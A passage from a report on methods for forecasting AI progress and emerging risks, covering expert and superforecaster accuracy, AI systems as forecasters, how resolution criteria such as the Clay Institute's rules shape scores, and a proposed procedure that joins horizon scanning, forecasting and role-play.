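| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
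| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(A new OpenAI model raised the starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified to 24% and 72% around the time of the survey, which made those forecasts easier for anyone who had noticed.)

The forecasters were good at continuing a measured trend and worse at predicting its effects on the world. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score on these questions is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions is a very small sample. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI stopped using that category.

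*Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the most ambitious current survey, which questions experts and the public every month. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the organisers can see who changes their mind and when. In the spring of 2026 they asked how long a software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record stood at 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

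### When the small print decides the answer

LEAP's organisers also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and people had solved only one. The median probability for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

In September 2026, AI solved another open problem, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the problem had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and published a computer-checked proof. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes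 Millennium Prize problem* (2026), "We didn't expect it to solve any."

But the LEAP question is still open. It resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped produce LEAP, had read those rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a probability of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

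The two-year wait cannot end before September 2028, so the 2% forecast should receive a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI produced the proof more than a year before the deadline. The institute may not make its announcement even by 2030. Mayland noted that seven years passed between the publication of the only earlier solution and the institute's announcement. An official who saw "2% by 2027" without the detailed terms would have been badly misled.

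On the website Metaculus, 17 forecasters answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which required an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed proof. Their median date is December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. People could argue about whether OpenAI's system operated independently. The company's researchers chose the problems, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said they began only after OpenAI received information about closely related work by him and a colleague. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen that work before its release.

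There had also been qualitative signs. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reported that mathematicians had begun to name the fluid problem as the next to be solved. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland gave this statement more weight than anything else, and suspected that other panellists had not seen it or had discounted it. The organisers could have used a short scan to show the whole panel such signs before asking for numerical forecasts.

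The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, were worse. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus had shown a date of about 2035 just before the announcement, and one in the 2040s as recently as July. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, since many people don't update theirs. Claude had put the chance of success at 0.05% for a 40-day window. Its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone was asking, because the question was itself a hint that a proof might already exist.

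### AI systems as forecasters

AI can also make the forecasts. ForecastBench continually tests how well AI systems predict economic and other data series, as well as events from forecasting websites and prediction markets. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best one, from the company Cassi AI, the *p*-value for a difference was 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't rule out a modest gap in either direction.

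The comparison also relies on old human forecasts. The organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistics to extend the comparison to later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to measuring improving machines against a human baseline that had not been updated. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but the organisers had already acknowledged the same limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

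Another problem, raised by Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, is that a system can do well on the market questions by copying the current market price, which the organisers give to forecasters. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August reliably beat that price. A high score on those questions may therefore come more from the market price than from the system's own forecasting.

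Results elsewhere were less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters on Metaculus. The bots trailed in all four, by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by May 2026 AI was approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd but was still far behind the professionals.

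For the Centre's purposes, the time span of the forecasts matters more than the exact ranking of the forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest periods. AI systems could already update hundreds of short-run forecasts every day, which would be impractical for a human panel. There is no comparable evidence that they can estimate the risk of a catastrophe in 2060, and a system that relies on market prices will have none to use for an issue that nobody has yet raised.

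### Accuracy beyond ten years

Very few people have recorded probabilities and then waited more than a decade to check them. In one exception, Philip Tetlock and others checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, covering periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than a new technology. Japan's Delphi surveys cover similar periods, but their experts mostly gave dates instead of probabilities.

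*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in survey results published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The researchers may have been learning from progress. But earlier forecasters had often placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the forecast, and 2047 was 24 years ahead in 2023. LEAP's experts, using a different definition, gave a median of 2050 in 2026, also 24 years ahead. These medians don't show whether the experts are following evidence or repeating a habit.

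Karger and colleagues thought forecasting could be useful even when its long-range accuracy is poor. They expected the most valuable participants to be those who update their forecasts well over one to five years, soon enough to adjust a policy. Such updating works for dangers that build up gradually and give warning, but it is less helpful when the first clear sign arrives too late for anyone to act.

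### Joining the methods

No published study appears to have compared what similar panels anticipated when one did a horizon scan and the other a forecasting exercise on the same subject. The available records suggest that the two methods fail in different ways. The 2020 bioengineering panel missed the use of chatbots in biology. The 2022 tournament included questions about language models, but its participants gave low probabilities to what happened.

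An organisation could use each method to cover for the other's weakness. Continuing with gene drives, the procedure might run as follows.

1. **Scan.** A varied panel proposes and ranks issues. For each one it records how harm could come about and what would count as an early sign.
2. **Write questions.** A small group turns each of the top issues into three to five dated questions. Someone outside the group then looks for loopholes like the Clay Institute's two-year wait.
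3. **Forecast and update.** Panellists give probabilities using the IDEA protocol and revise them every few months, with AI forecasts alongside for comparison.
4. **Role-play the responses.** Teams act out a specific dispute, such as one between a country that has authorised a release and a neighbour whose mosquitoes would be affected.
5. **Return to the scan.** The organisers add anything that surprised the forecasters or players to the next long list.

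Mayland's approach to another LEAP question shows what the third step can involve. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double each year, which gives

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027 and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030.

The experts' median for 2027 was much higher, at 7.3%. Mayland then did a pre-mortem, imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. One answer was a regulatory backlash after an accident, which an organiser could send back to the scanning panel as a possible issue.

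The evidence for these steps is uneven, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Researchers have tested forecasting with discussion and updating on hundreds of questions, mostly over a year or less. They have checked only a few scans, usually their own, and have tested role-play on single decisions in real conflicts. The second step has the least support. Karger and colleagues described the simplest question clusters as based on informed observers' hunches, and most of the long-run outcomes needed to check them are not yet known.

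An organisation could begin with a small trial, randomly choosing half of the issues on a shortlist, writing forecasting questions for those, and leaving the others as paragraphs. Two years later, it could ask officials what they remembered and what they had done about each issue. The trial would show whether adding probabilities makes officials more likely to act, but not which method predicts better.

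Organisers should also consider information hazards before the second step. A question precise enough to resolve may reveal more than a short summary, because it has to specify what an attacker would need to achieve. Karger and colleagues wanted tournaments to screen out questions that would help people with bad intentions.

A scan is the wrong choice when an organisation already knows what it is worried about. A health ministry deciding how many doses of a vaccine to buy needs estimates of demand and risk, and a list of 15 more issues would only delay the decision. A scan also wastes the panel's time if nobody has the money or authority to follow it up.

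A probability forecast is a poor choice when nobody can define the event, or when every plausible answer would lead to the same decision. It can do harm when a panel has no relevant evidence and readers will treat the number as a measurement. In those cases, it would be more honest to offer a range of scenarios or a plan that works under several of them.

Role-play adds little when the outcome doesn't depend on how people respond to one another. For example, it could help players explore who would get the first pig kidneys, but not how long the kidneys will last.
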